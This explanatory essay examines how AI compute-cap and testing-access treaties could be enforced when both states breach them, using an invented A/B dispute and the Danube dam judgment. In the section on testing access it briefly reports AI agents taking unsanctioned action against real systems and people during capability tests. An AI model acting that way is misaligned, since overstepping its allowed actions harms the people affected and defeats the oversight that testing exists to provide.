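# Enforcing AI compute and testing-access agreements when both sides have breached them

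## The agreements, the duties in them and a worked case

States have long used agreements to restrain dangerous technologies, such as nuclear and biological weapons, and in recent years researchers have drafted similar agreements for artificial intelligence (AI). These drafts often require a state to keep the computing power used for any single AI model below a fixed limit, or to let foreign experts examine its most capable models. Mutual non-compliance occurs when each party to an agreement has broken at least one of its duties under it. This can arise when one party withholds something it owes and the other responds with a breach of its own. Mutual non-compliance is harder to resolve than a one-sided breach because the party that complains has also given cause for complaint.

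### What a compute cap requires

Compute, short for computing power, is one of three inputs to AI development, along with data and algorithms (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024, *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*). A compute cap limits the computation that a developer may use to train an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. Training a large model takes so many of these that the figures are written as powers of ten, and 10^27 FLOP is a one followed by 27 zeros. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need nearly 32,000 years to complete that many. A hundred thousand such chips working together without a pause would need about 116 days, though an actual run would take longer because real clusters lose time moving data between chips.

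FLOP measures an amount of work, whereas FLOPS usually means a speed, in operations per second. Bernabei and colleagues describe the legal thresholds as speeds, although the thresholds are totals. The mistake matters in a treaty because a limit on speed would restrict the size of a data centre but let its owner run it for longer, while a limit on the total restricts the resulting model.

Governments already write such numbers into law, but a developer that crosses one takes on extra obligations and can carry on. The European Union's AI Act has stricter rules for models above 10^25 FLOP, and a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required companies to report training plans above 10^26. California's Senate Bill 53 also attaches its duties at 10^26 (discussed alongside the European rules in Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power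 Jurisdictions*). Under a cap, any run above the number is a breach, however careful the developer was. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, an early draft of which Andrea Miotti worked on, takes this approach. So does *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would track AI chips to check compliance.

A compute cap slows AI progress but does not stop it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that models would keep improving even under a limit below current practice, because training data and algorithms get better. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, each step up in capability needs multiplicatively more compute, so exceeding the cap by 50% probably raises capability by much less than 50%. That may not matter to the other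 party, which agreed to a specific number, because a cap that each side can exceed a little no longer works as a limit.

The drafters also have to define a training run. Developers commonly train a model in stages, first on a large body of text and then on narrower tasks. If the cap applied to each stage separately, a developer could get around it by splitting one large run into several smaller ones.

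### What testing access requires

Testing access is the right of outside experts to examine an AI model, for example before its release. The case for it starts from a lack of trust, since according to Just Security no credible mechanisms exist to verify claims about model capabilities, training runs or safety measures. Testers can fill part of that gap by observing what a finished model does, though its behaviour is poor evidence of how much compute went into it.

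"Access" can mean very different arrangements. Testers with the least access type questions and read the answers, as a customer would. Those with the most might inspect the model's internal parameters, read training records and question the staff. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in November 2026 that US law should embed independent evaluators in AI companies with "employee-like access". Under the treaty proposed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), audits would cover a company's information security and governance practices as well as its models, and an international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits.

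Deeper access helps testers find more, but it also increases what they could leak. Experts from a rival state who spend ten days with an unreleased model may go home knowing something about how to build one. Testing can also go wrong unintentionally. Schwab and colleagues cite July 2026 accounts from the UK AI Security Institute and two developers describing AI agents that took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. A host state can therefore have honest reasons for cancelling a visit, but it can also invent them. Outsiders will not be able to tell the difference unless the agreement sets terms on confidentiality, where and how testing takes place, and who may cancel a visit.

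The host state makes the promise, but a private company usually holds the model, so the state also needs domestic power to make the company grant access. Such powers are rare. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no leading AI developer and found only 22 percent of the relevant provisions in binding law. Outside the European Union, none of the twenty imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. The sample leaves out the United States and China, where companies build most of the strongest models, so it shows how little law most potential treaty partners could rely on, but not what powers the two most important states have.

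### What exists in December 2026

No binding treaty known to be in force as of December 2026 imposes a compute cap or a duty of testing access. The closest in legal form is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024 and covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. To enter into force, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. By September 2026 only the European Union had deposited one, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. The aims reported in Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) are cooperation and AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", and they include neither a compute cap nor test visits.

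The United States and China have moved closer on other subjects. After a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). In November, in Shenzhen, their presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). More than a week later, neither government had explained how that would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

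Amodei has proposed going further, with an accord with China modelled on the SALT treaties, the Cold War limits on strategic weapons. It would include a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves. Il Giornale's *Il freno d’emergenza dell’Ia* describes the proposal and reports that President Trump rejected the idea of global rules at Shenzhen, then soon afterwards showed he was open to common guardrails with China. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, an essay dated 3 December, sees little hope for now of a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of AI development.

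### Treaty, pledge and contract

The legal consequences of breaking a promise depend on what kind of promise it was. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, the main written source on treaties, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. A document's title does not determine whether it is binding. In 1994 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states, held that the signed minutes of a foreign ministers' meeting bound Qatar and Bahrain because the text recorded commitments that both governments had accepted. A signed treaty may not be binding yet, since many treaties take effect only after ratification, the formal act by which a state consents to them. Until then, a signatory has a lighter duty to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

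A non-binding pledge creates a political expectation but no legal duty. A recent example is the accord that AI executives and President Trump signed at the White House in September 2026, although its parties were mostly companies. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, describes the accord as "morally binding" and points out that company boards remain in charge of the audits, while no government body collects the results or penalises violations. When two states exchange such pledges and one breaks its pledge, the other may drop its own without needing a legal excuse. International lawyers call this retorsion, an unfriendly act that breaks no legal obligation.

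Contracts are binding under national law, and a court or an arbitrator enforces them. The parties are typically an AI company and a testing body, or a chip maker and its customer, though a state can sign a contract too. One test visit could rest on all three kinds of promise. A treaty might oblige the state to admit the testers, a contract between the company and the testing body might set the confidentiality rules, and the company might have publicly pledged to cooperate. If the company then refuses to let the testers in, the testing body may sue for breach of contract and the other state may have a claim under the treaty, but neither can enforce the pledge.

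### Two bodies of law

For a binding treaty, the dispute has to pass through two sets of rules, which governments often run together in their public statements.

The law of treaties determines whether the duty still exists. A treaty in force binds its parties, who must perform it in good faith and can end it only on recognised grounds. Article 54 of the Vienna Convention, which Finke quotes, allows termination under the treaty's own provisions or with the consent of all the parties. The Convention has further rules for treaties with no exit clause, for a fundamental change of circumstances and for material breach. A material breach is repudiation of the treaty or violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. Many of these rules also bind states outside the Convention, as customary law.

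The law of state responsibility governs what follows when a state breaks an international duty. Its main text is a set of articles that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, finished in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments rely on them heavily. They centre on internationally wrongful acts, meaning conduct that is attributable to a state and breaches one of its international obligations. The wrongdoer must stop and repair the harm. The state to which it owed the obligation, called the injured state, may take countermeasures under strict conditions. Countermeasures are non-forcible acts that would normally be unlawful but are excused because they aim to make the wrongdoer comply.

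Officials use the word "countermeasures" more loosely. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures in November 2026 against new US limits on chip exports. The term alone is not enough to tell whether the planned step would break a legal duty and therefore need an excuse.

A state that terminates a treaty claims to be free of its treaty duties from then on, while a state that takes a countermeasure accepts that the duty continues but claims a temporary excuse for not performing it. The two claims have different conditions, and a government that makes both in the same month may weaken each.

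### The worked case

The following dispute is invented. States A and B have a treaty in force with three main terms. No training run in either state may use more than 10^27 FLOP. Each side may make four ten-day visits a year to test the other's most capable models. A must license the export of 100,000 advanced AI chips to B every year. The treaty has no clause on breach or withdrawal.

| Month | What happens | Treaty duty concerned |
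|---|---|---|
| February | A refuses two test visits, alleging that B's testers leaked information | Testing access |
| April | B completes a training run of 1.5 x 10^27 FLOP and calls it a reply to A's refusal | Compute cap |
| May | A stops all visits and all chip licences | Testing access and chip licences |
| June | A gives ten days' notice that it is terminating the treaty | The treaty as a whole |

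The cap and the visits bind both states, so either can respond to a breach in kind. Only A owes chip licences, which gives it a means of pressure that B lacks. That pressure is strong because a year's allotment of chips, if each performs 10^15 operations a second, could complete a run at the cap in about four months. US chip export licences are a rough real-world counterpart. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip that China could buy under US licence, a few days after the US Commerce Department had tightened its chip restrictions. The US uses such licences as an instrument of its own policy, whereas A has promised them by treaty.

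The dates in the table raise a problem for B's explanation. On 100,000 chips of that speed, a run of 1.5 x 10^27 FLOP takes about 174 days even without interruptions. To start after A's first refusal in February and finish by the end of April, B would have needed roughly 200,000 chips or more. Either B had a cluster of that size, or the run began before A's first refusal and so could not have been a reply to it. The facts don't establish which is true, or whether A's allegation about the leaks is correct.

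By June each government has a list of grievances, and each list is partly accurate. Did B's testers leak anything, and if so, was A entitled to refuse the next two visits? If a private company carried out the April run, does it count as a breach by B? Is the treaty still in force after ten days' notice, or did it lose its force earlier, when both sides had stopped complying? Can B demand its chips while it holds a model that the treaty forbade, and can A complain about that model after shutting out testers who came under the same treaty? If A was entitled to respond in May, was it entitled to stop everything? If neither side will move first, must they negotiate, and what could they agree to do about a model that already exists?

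## Proving a breach and tying it to a state

Whether A or B may retaliate, terminate the treaty or demand performance depends on what each did. A claim that both sides have breached an agreement can describe four situations, each with a different legal result.

The two breaches may be unrelated. A might have refused the visits to keep a new model secret, while a company in B trained an oversized model because it expected customers to pay for it. Each state is then responsible for its own conduct, and neither can excuse that conduct as a response to the other's breach.

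One breach may also provoke another, and responsibility then depends partly on whether the reply was lawful. In the dispute behind the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), Hungary abandoned its part of a joint dam project and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting most of the Danube. The Court held that both had acted wrongfully and that the diversion was not a lawful countermeasure because it was disproportionate. If it had been lawful, Hungary alone would have been responsible. An observer could not distinguish these two situations by conduct alone, since in both, each state has stopped doing something the treaty requires.

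Both sides may also lack proof. A alleges a leak, and if B denied the April run, A might have only an estimate of its size. A government that calls this mutual breach is treating two allegations as findings.

### When a company's conduct counts as the state's

A state is responsible for what its own organs do, but generally not for what its citizens and companies do. The International Law Commission (2007) explains in the commentary to its articles on state responsibility that this rule respects the autonomy of people who act on their own account. Three of the articles matter most for AI companies.

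Article 4 covers organs of the state at every level, including courts, legislatures and local authorities. The ministry that cancelled the test visits and the office that stopped the chip licences are organs of A, so both decisions count as acts of A.

Article 5 covers bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, but only while they are exercising it. A railway company with police powers acts for the state when it polices its stations, but not when it sells tickets. By the same reasoning, a cloud provider with a legal power to inspect its customers' training runs would act for the state during an inspection, but not when it trained its own model.

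Article 8 covers private persons who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control, and the control must extend to the specific operation. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had heavily subsidised the Nicaraguan contra rebels, but declined to hold it responsible for everything they had done. State ownership of a company is not enough unless the state used its ownership to obtain the particular result. B would therefore be responsible for a run that it ordered to exceed the cap, but not for every run in a data centre it subsidised.

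If none of these articles applies, A can still argue that B broke its own duty to control the company. A state is not responsible for a crowd's seizure of an embassy, but it is responsible for failing to take all necessary steps to protect the building or regain control of it. How much B had to do depends on the wording of the treaty. According to the International Law Commission, a duty to prevent something usually requires a state to take all reasonable or necessary measures, not to guarantee that the event will never happen. Under such a duty, B could defend itself by showing that it had licensed large runs, inspected data centres and punished violations. But the treaty in the worked case provides that no training run in either state may exceed the cap. A can read that as a guarantee covering private companies, in which case B's diligence would be no defence.

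On either reading, B could not excuse itself by arguing that its domestic law gave it no power over the company, because a state cannot rely on its internal law to justify a breach. This rule would leave many governments exposed, because few of the jurisdictions Schwab and colleagues surveyed have binding rules for developers.

B will also struggle to claim that a company acted alone, because its government called the April run a reply to A's refusal and so presented it as an act of state. Under Article 11, a state is responsible for private conduct that it acknowledges and adopts as its own.

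The leak allegation raises similar problems for A. If the testers were B's officials, B is responsible for what they did in their official capacity, even if they disobeyed instructions. B may not be responsible for a tester who sold notes privately after going home. A must also identify a duty that the leak breached, and none of the treaty's three main terms concerns confidentiality. A could argue that performing the treaty in good faith includes keeping secrets, but an express clause would be a much firmer basis.

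### When preparation becomes a breach

Czechoslovakia spent almost a year building works to divert the Danube before it dammed the river in October 1992. In paragraph 79 of its judgment, the International Court of Justice held that the construction was not yet a wrongful act. Czechoslovakia was building on its own territory and could have abandoned the works if it had reached an agreement with Hungary, so the construction "did not therefore predetermine the final decision". The breach occurred when Czechoslovakia dammed the river. The International Law Commission also distinguishes preparing a wrongful act from committing one, and adds that applying the distinction is a matter of judgement and degree that depends on the facts and the duty in question.

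A data centre that can complete a run of 1.5 x 10^27 FLOP can also complete many smaller ones. Building it is therefore at most preparation for a breach, unless the treaty limits data centres as well as runs.

Starting the run is closer to a breach. But a developer that stops at 0.9 x 10^27 FLOP has complied with the cap, whatever it originally planned, so the Court's reasoning suggests that the early weeks are still preparation. Intention is not the test, though A could object that nobody spends so much on a run without intending to finish it. An operator can also halt a run more easily than a state can remove a dam. It would be more serious if B's government declared that the cap no longer bound it, which could be a material breach by repudiation even before any run began.

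B breaches the cap when the run passes 10^27 FLOP, and continuing to the end of the run makes the breach larger. On 100,000 chips at full speed, a run of 1.5 x 10^27 FLOP that ended on 30 April would have begun in early November and passed the cap in early March. B could therefore say that it decided to continue past the cap in response to A's refusals in February, even though it had started the run for other reasons.

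A could answer with Article 15, which covers breaches that consist of a series of acts. Once enough acts have occurred to complete such a breach, it counts as having begun with the first. That would place B's breach in November, before A had refused anything. However, the International Law Commission limits the article to duties that concern conduct in the aggregate, and its examples are genocide, apartheid and systematic discrimination. A single training run looks more like one long act. The argument would be stronger if B had trained the model in separate stages and the treaty counted them together.

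Under Article 14, lasting effects do not turn a completed breach into a continuing one. B's breach of the cap therefore ended with the run, even though the model still exists, unless the treaty also forbids keeping or using an oversized model. A's breach continues for as long as its policy of refusing to admit testers or license chips stays in place.

### What monitors can establish

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the monitoring of a compute limit into three tasks: watching declared sites, tracking new chips and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They consider declared sites manageable if inspectors have continuing access, supported by cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work, and new chips traceable because very few companies can make them. They are much less confident about undeclared sites, which become harder to find as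 the amount of compute needed for a violation falls. The research group Epoch AI used public sources to locate facilities that house 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It looked only for large sites, so a determined government could find more.

No single method is enough. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes inspections, cameras, suppliers' records and satellite images as checks that can support one another. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought inspectors could begin counting chips immediately, but most of the more technical methods needed years of research. They expected that proving known chips had not been used in a large training run would be difficult. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) still say that the available mechanisms vary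 in maturity and need further testing.

Once monitors have found the chips, they have to work out how much computation a run used. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, compare two methods. One multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and the share of peak speed that the chips actually achieved, known as utilisation. The other uses the design of the model:

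training compute ≈ 6 x active parameters x training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the small pieces of text it learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and the learning step that follows takes about four more, which gives the factor of six. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, this formula gives 3.8 x 10^25 FLOP, about 6 percent less than the 4.06 x 10^25 from a more detailed calculation. Even when researchers had to guess some of the inputs, the hardware and design methods have usually agreed, differing by at most a factor of two.

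Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation because it reveals less about how a company builds its models. The method still needs the operator's records of utilisation, which usually lies between 20 and 60 percent in language-model training. Suppose A knew that B had run 200,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, for 217 days. Without the utilisation figure, A could say only that the run used between 0.75 and 2.25 x 10^27 FLOP, which does not establish a breach.

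Utilisation also affects who breached first. If B's 100,000 chips ran at full speed, they passed the cap in early March, after A's refusals. If they ran at 60 percent, a run that ended on the same day would have passed it in late January, before the refusals. B's claim that it was responding to A's refusals therefore depends on operating records that B holds. The treaty gives A no right to see those records, and A's four visits a year are for testing models.

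The parties also need to agree on which computation to count. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, tells developers to include computation used to generate private synthetic data for training, even for samples they later discard. They may leave out computation used only to evaluate the model. If B used 0.95 x 10^27 FLOP to train a model and another 0.1 x 10^27 to generate its data, it would exceed the cap under the European method but comply under one that excluded data generation. Unless the treaty specified which method to use, the two governments could reasonably disagree about whether B had breached it.

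Testing access is easier to assess in one respect, because a cancelled visit leaves letters and travel records. It is harder to show that a completed visit was genuine, since a host can allow every agreed visit and still leave the visitors unsure what they tested. Scher and Thiergart identified three difficulties: ensuring that testers receive the correct model, protecting both sides' secrets and making the tests informative. Secure hardware that runs only code both sides have approved could help with the first two, though they warned that existing chips might not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. The third was difficult because the science of evaluation was at an early stage.

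### What inspection exposes

More access would settle some of these disputes, but it would also reveal information unrelated to compliance. An article in War on the Rocks points out that the same cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector who checks a training run there could learn how quickly the state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how a leading laboratory organises its work. Inspectors' records may also reveal more later, as analytical tools improve.

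Nuclear negotiators faced a similar trade-off in 1963. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so a complete test ban needed on-site inspections, which could also be used for spying. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty to tolerate. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

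War on the Rocks proposes monitoring systems that separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state check what leaves the site. It is still uncertain whether such a system could withstand a determined government. Until one exists, A's fear of a leak and B's reluctance to hand over its records may both be sincere, but each side will suspect the other of concealment.

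### Measurement error and the cap

An estimate above the cap proves a breach only if it exceeds the cap by more than the possible measurement error. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that the European guidelines require estimates of training compute to be accurate within 30 percent. Suppose A and B had adopted that standard, so that the true figure lay within 30 percent of the estimate. If the estimate were 1.5 x 10^27 FLOP, the true figure would be at least 1.5 x 0.7 = 1.05 x 10^27, which is above the cap. If the estimate were 1.2 x 10^27, the true figure could be as low as 0.84 x 10^27, so B may have complied. The table, in units of 10^27 FLOP, adds two estimates and shows how the results change if the error could be as large as a factor of two.

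| Estimate | Range with a 30% error | Range with a factor-of-two error | Does it prove a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 1.54 to 2.86 | 1.1 to 4.4 | Yes, with either error |
| 1.5 | 1.05 to 1.95 | 0.75 to 3.0 | Only with the 30% error |
| 1.2 | 0.84 to 1.56 | 0.6 to 2.4 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.63 to 1.17 | 0.45 to 1.8 | No |

With a 30 percent error, A needs an estimate above about 1.43 x 10^27 FLOP to prove a breach, and B needs one below about 0.77 x 10^27 to prove compliance. An estimate between those figures cannot prove either case alone, and an honest inspector would have to report it as inconclusive. The error does not change the cap, so if B's own records show 1.2 x 10^27 FLOP, B has breached the treaty even though A cannot prove it.

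In the worked case, B itself gave the figure of 1.5 x 10^27. That admission is better evidence than any outside estimate A could produce, but it does not show when the run passed the cap.

### Acting on a mistaken finding

Governments often have to respond before the evidence is complete. International law lets an injured state judge for itself whether a breach has occurred, but the International Law Commission warns that a state which takes countermeasures on that basis does so "at its own risk". Countermeasures require an actual wrongful act, not just an honest and reasonable belief that one occurred, and a state that judges wrongly may be responsible for its own non-performance.

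This puts both parties at risk because neither can be sure whether B's testers leaked anything. If they didn't, A had no wrongful act to respond to in February, and its refusals were breaches even if its minister had a convincing intelligence report. If they did, and A's refusals were a lawful response, B had no breach by A to retaliate against, and its government had no excuse for exceeding the cap.

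## Whether a treaty survives breach by both sides

A breach, however serious, does not end a treaty by itself. It may give the other party a right to end or suspend the treaty, but both parties must keep meeting their obligations until that party has properly used the right. State A claims it used this right in June. Whether A succeeded depends on what State B did, how A gave notice, and how far A's own breaches count against it.

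### Material breach under Article 60

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention limits this right to cases of material breach, which means repudiating the treaty or violating an essential provision. Lawyers disagree about whether a trivial violation of an essential provision, such as a run of 1.01 x 10^27 FLOP, is material. B's run exceeded the treaty's central limit by half, so a tribunal would probably find the breach material.

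A's conduct is harder to classify. In February it refused two of the year's four visits, which A could describe as a limited dispute about two teams of testers. In May it stopped all visits and all chip licences, withholding everything it owed under two of the treaty's three main terms. B has a good case that this was also a material breach.

In a two-party treaty, a material breach by one side entitles the other to terminate the treaty or to suspend it in whole or in part. A therefore had milder options in June, such as suspending the chip licences while leaving the cap and the visits in place.

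A party to a multilateral treaty has less freedom to respond to a breach than a party to a bilateral one, because it cannot terminate the whole treaty alone. The parties other than the defaulting state can terminate or suspend the treaty by unanimous agreement, either in their relations with that state or among all parties. A party specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the defaulting state. Any party except the defaulting state can also suspend its own performance if the breach radically changes every party's position. Lawyers usually give disarmament treaties as the example, and a compute cap would probably qualify, because one state's model that exceeds the cap puts every state that complied at a disadvantage.

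Article 60 has no rule for a treaty that both parties have breached. It refers to "one of the parties" and "the other", as if only one could be in breach.

### Notice and objection

Under Articles 65 to 67, a state must notify the other parties in writing of what it intends to do and why, then wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. If nobody objects, it can carry out the measure by sending a formal instrument. If another party objects, the parties must seek a settlement through negotiation, mediation, arbitration or other peaceful means. If they haven't reached one after twelve months, Article 66 allows either side to start conciliation, which normally ends in a non-binding report. A determined objector can therefore leave a treaty's status in doubt for a long time.

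Not every state has accepted this procedure. The Convention entered into force on 27 January 1980 (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, 1980), but the United States has signed it without ever ratifying it. In their dam dispute before the International Court of Justice, Hungary and Slovakia, Czechoslovakia's successor, agreed that Articles 65 to 67 at least generally reflect customary law and contain principles based on a duty to act in good faith. The Court noted their agreement, but in 2006 it held that Article 66 is not customary law. Two states outside the Convention would therefore probably owe each other reasons, reasonable notice and an honest attempt to settle, but not conciliation. The notice period is also more flexible under customary law, since the Court has said that its proper length varies with the case.

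### The dams on the Danube

The closest precedent for the quarrel between A and B is the Danube dispute. In the Danube dispute, both states broke a two-party treaty, and the one that broke it first then tried to end it.

Fitzmaurice, in *The Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Case and Water Law*, traces the dam project back to 1951. Hungary and Czechoslovakia signed the treaty for it in September 1977. They agreed to build two linked systems of dams, locks and power stations, one at Gabčíkovo in Czechoslovakia and a smaller one downstream at Nagymaros in Hungary. A canal on Czechoslovak territory would carry river water to the Gabčíkovo turbines, which would run mainly during peak demand, and Nagymaros would even out the resulting surges. The two states would split the costs equally, own the main works jointly and share the electricity. The treaty had no termination clause.

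Hungary asked to slow the work in 1983 and to speed it up in early 1989. Three months after the second request was granted, Hungary suspended construction at Nagymaros amid growing criticism of the project's environmental effects. In July 1989 it also suspended work at Dunakiliti, where a dam on Hungarian soil was to divert the river into the canal, and in October it abandoned Nagymaros altogether. By then the two states had been building for eleven years. That spring, the Gabčíkovo dam had been 85 percent complete and the Dunakiliti dam 90 percent, while Nagymaros had little more than dykes and a temporary enclosure for the builders.

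Czechoslovakia was left with a nearly finished power station and no water to run it. It repeatedly asked Hungary to resume work and looked for alternatives. A Bratislava engineering firm proposed seven, but only one, Variant C, could go ahead without Hungary. Variant C involved a new dam upstream at Čunovo, where Czechoslovakia owned both banks.

Czechoslovakia began building that dam in November 1991. Hungary protested, and in March 1992 its parliament authorised the government to terminate the treaty unless the work stopped by the end of April. The European Commission offered to mediate, but Czechoslovakia refused to halt construction in the meantime. On 19 May Hungary gave notice that the treaty would end on 25 May. Czechoslovakia carried on, and in late October it closed the Danube and sent 80 to 90 percent of its water into the canal.

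Czechoslovakia broke up at the end of that year. Slovakia took over the Czechoslovak side of the dispute and agreed with Hungary to take the case to the International Court of Justice.

### Why the treaty survived

The International Court of Justice held in 1997, by eleven votes to four, that Hungary's notice had not ended the treaty (reasoning at paras. 98–114). The treaty had no termination clause, and the Court found nothing to suggest that the two states had meant to allow withdrawal from a long-term joint investment. Hungary therefore needed one of the limited grounds for termination in the Vienna Convention, which the Court applied as customary law because both states had ratified the Convention only after concluding the treaty.

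Hungary put forward five arguments for its notice, and the Court dealt quickly with four of them:

- Environmental necessity can excuse a state for not performing a treaty, but it does not end the treaty. The duties lie dormant and revive when the emergency passes.
- Performance had not become impossible. If joint operation was no longer possible, that was originally because Hungary had not built most of its share, and a state cannot rely on an impossibility that its own breach created.
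- The end of communism, the project's lower expected profits and better environmental knowledge did not radically change what the parties still had to do.
- The two states could apply new environmental standards through the treaty's own clauses on water quality and nature.

Hungary's remaining argument was material breach. The Court held that only a breach of the treaty itself can justify termination. If a state violates other treaties or general international law, the injured state may be able to take countermeasures, but it cannot terminate the treaty. Hungary's argument failed because Czechoslovakia had not yet broken the treaty on 19 May or 25 May. Building the Čunovo dam was only preparation, so the termination came five months too early.

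That finding was enough to reject the notice, but the Court added a second reason in paragraph 110. Czechoslovakia had diverted the river as a result of Hungary's own earlier wrong. Hungary had therefore prejudiced its right to terminate, and would have done so even if the diversion had come before the notice. The Court cited a 1927 ruling by its predecessor, the Permanent Court of International Justice, in the *Factory at Chorzów* case that a party cannot complain of another's failure to perform if its own illegal act prevented the performance.

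Hungary also argued that both states had repudiated the treaty by their conduct, and that a two-party treaty cannot survive repudiation by both parties. In paragraph 114 the Court agreed that both had failed to comply, but held that their "reciprocal wrongful conduct" neither ended the treaty nor justified ending it. A contrary ruling would have allowed one state to set aside a treaty that both had carried out in considerable measure, over years and at great cost. The states could have ended it by mutual consent, but Czechoslovakia had consistently rejected Hungary's notice of termination.

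### The four dissenting votes

Only one of the four judges who voted against this finding thought that the conduct of both sides had ended the treaty. Rezek (1997), in *Declaration of Judge Rezek*, argued that treaties draw their force only from the will of the states that make them. He accepted that neither state could simply withdraw from a treaty of this kind. But each had already repudiated it, and in his view a formal notice from one of them was then enough to end it, regardless of who had defaulted first or how.

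Rezek's rule is persuasive for a treaty that neither side wants any more, but the Danube treaty was a poor example of one. Czechoslovakia broke it without trying to leave it. It kept asking Hungary to perform, and Slovakia later defended Variant C as the closest version of the original project that one state could build alone. The rule would also reward a state that wanted to escape a treaty, since that state could break it, wait for an unlawful reply and then declare it over. Rezek reduced this risk by holding that good faith still required both states to fulfil their remaining reciprocal duties, so he reached much the same practical result as the majority.

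The other three relied on Hungary's right to terminate for Czechoslovakia's breach. Schwebel (1997), in *Declaration of President Schwebel*, was not persuaded that Hungary had lost this right by defaulting first, and he considered the Czechoslovak breach already under way in May. In a dissent published with the judgment (International Court of Justice, 1997), Judge Géza Herczegh objected to treating the two wrongs as equivalent. Hungary had delayed a power station and caused financial losses, whereas Czechoslovakia had taken sole control of a river that the treaty placed under joint control. Herczegh thought the Court should have assessed how serious each breach was before drawing conclusions from the fact that both sides had breached.

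Fleischhauer (1997), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Fleischhauer*, dated the breach to November 1991, reasoning that good faith forbids a state to build works designed to frustrate a treaty in force, even on its own territory. Even if the notice was premature, he thought the October diversion cured the defect. Hungary could have withdrawn its letter and sent a new one after the river closed, so he called the majority's insistence on the date "extraordinary formalism".

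Fleischhauer accepted the *Chorzów* principle but denied that it applied, because in his view Hungary had not prevented Czechoslovakia from respecting Hungary's share of the water. Czechoslovakia could have terminated the treaty itself or offered Hungary a part in running Variant C. He argued that a state that breaches first does not become a "legal outlaw" that must endure any retaliation. It can still terminate the treaty over a disproportionate response, but it cannot claim full redress for that response.

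Fleischhauer's reading fits the *Chorzów* principle better than the majority's. The principle concerns a party that prevented performance, and Hungary had only provoked a breach. The majority's reading could also hold a state that committed a small breach to a treaty that the other side then broke on a much larger scale. A later tribunal would still begin with the majority's judgment, although that judgment formally binds only Hungary and Slovakia. The tribunal would have some room to depart from paragraph 110, because the Court had already found Hungary's termination notice premature on other grounds.

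### A treaty with nothing built

A could argue from the reference to great cost in paragraph 114 that the International Court of Justice was protecting an investment, and that a mere restraint deserves less protection. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had spent years on a system designed to work as a single unit. Under a compute cap, states mainly have to refrain from something, so if both stop observing it, no unfinished construction is wasted and neither side holds the other's property. The Danube treaty, unlike a cap, also attached rights and duties to a particular stretch of river, which is why the Court found that it bound Slovakia after Czechoslovakia dissolved.

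Hungary lost because it had no valid ground for termination. The Court treated the Convention's list of grounds as exhaustive, and mutual breach is not on it. The sums spent on the Danube help explain why the judges found Hungary's argument so disturbing, but mutual breach would not be a ground for terminating a cheaper treaty either.

A state that observes a cap also gives up models it could have trained, and B may have planned its data centres around the 100,000 chips that A promised each year. Both are harder to value than construction work, but a tribunal could count them as performance.

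The absence of joint works would matter more if A claimed that both states had agreed to abandon the treaty. Parties can end a treaty by consent at any time, and the Convention prescribes no particular form for that consent. If both governments ignored the cap for several years, sent no testers and stopped protesting, a tribunal might infer that they had abandoned the treaty. It would be much more reluctant to infer this if the treaty governed a jointly owned dam that somebody had to operate every day. If B wants to keep the treaty, it should therefore object to A's notice promptly and in writing.

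### India and the Indus Waters Treaty

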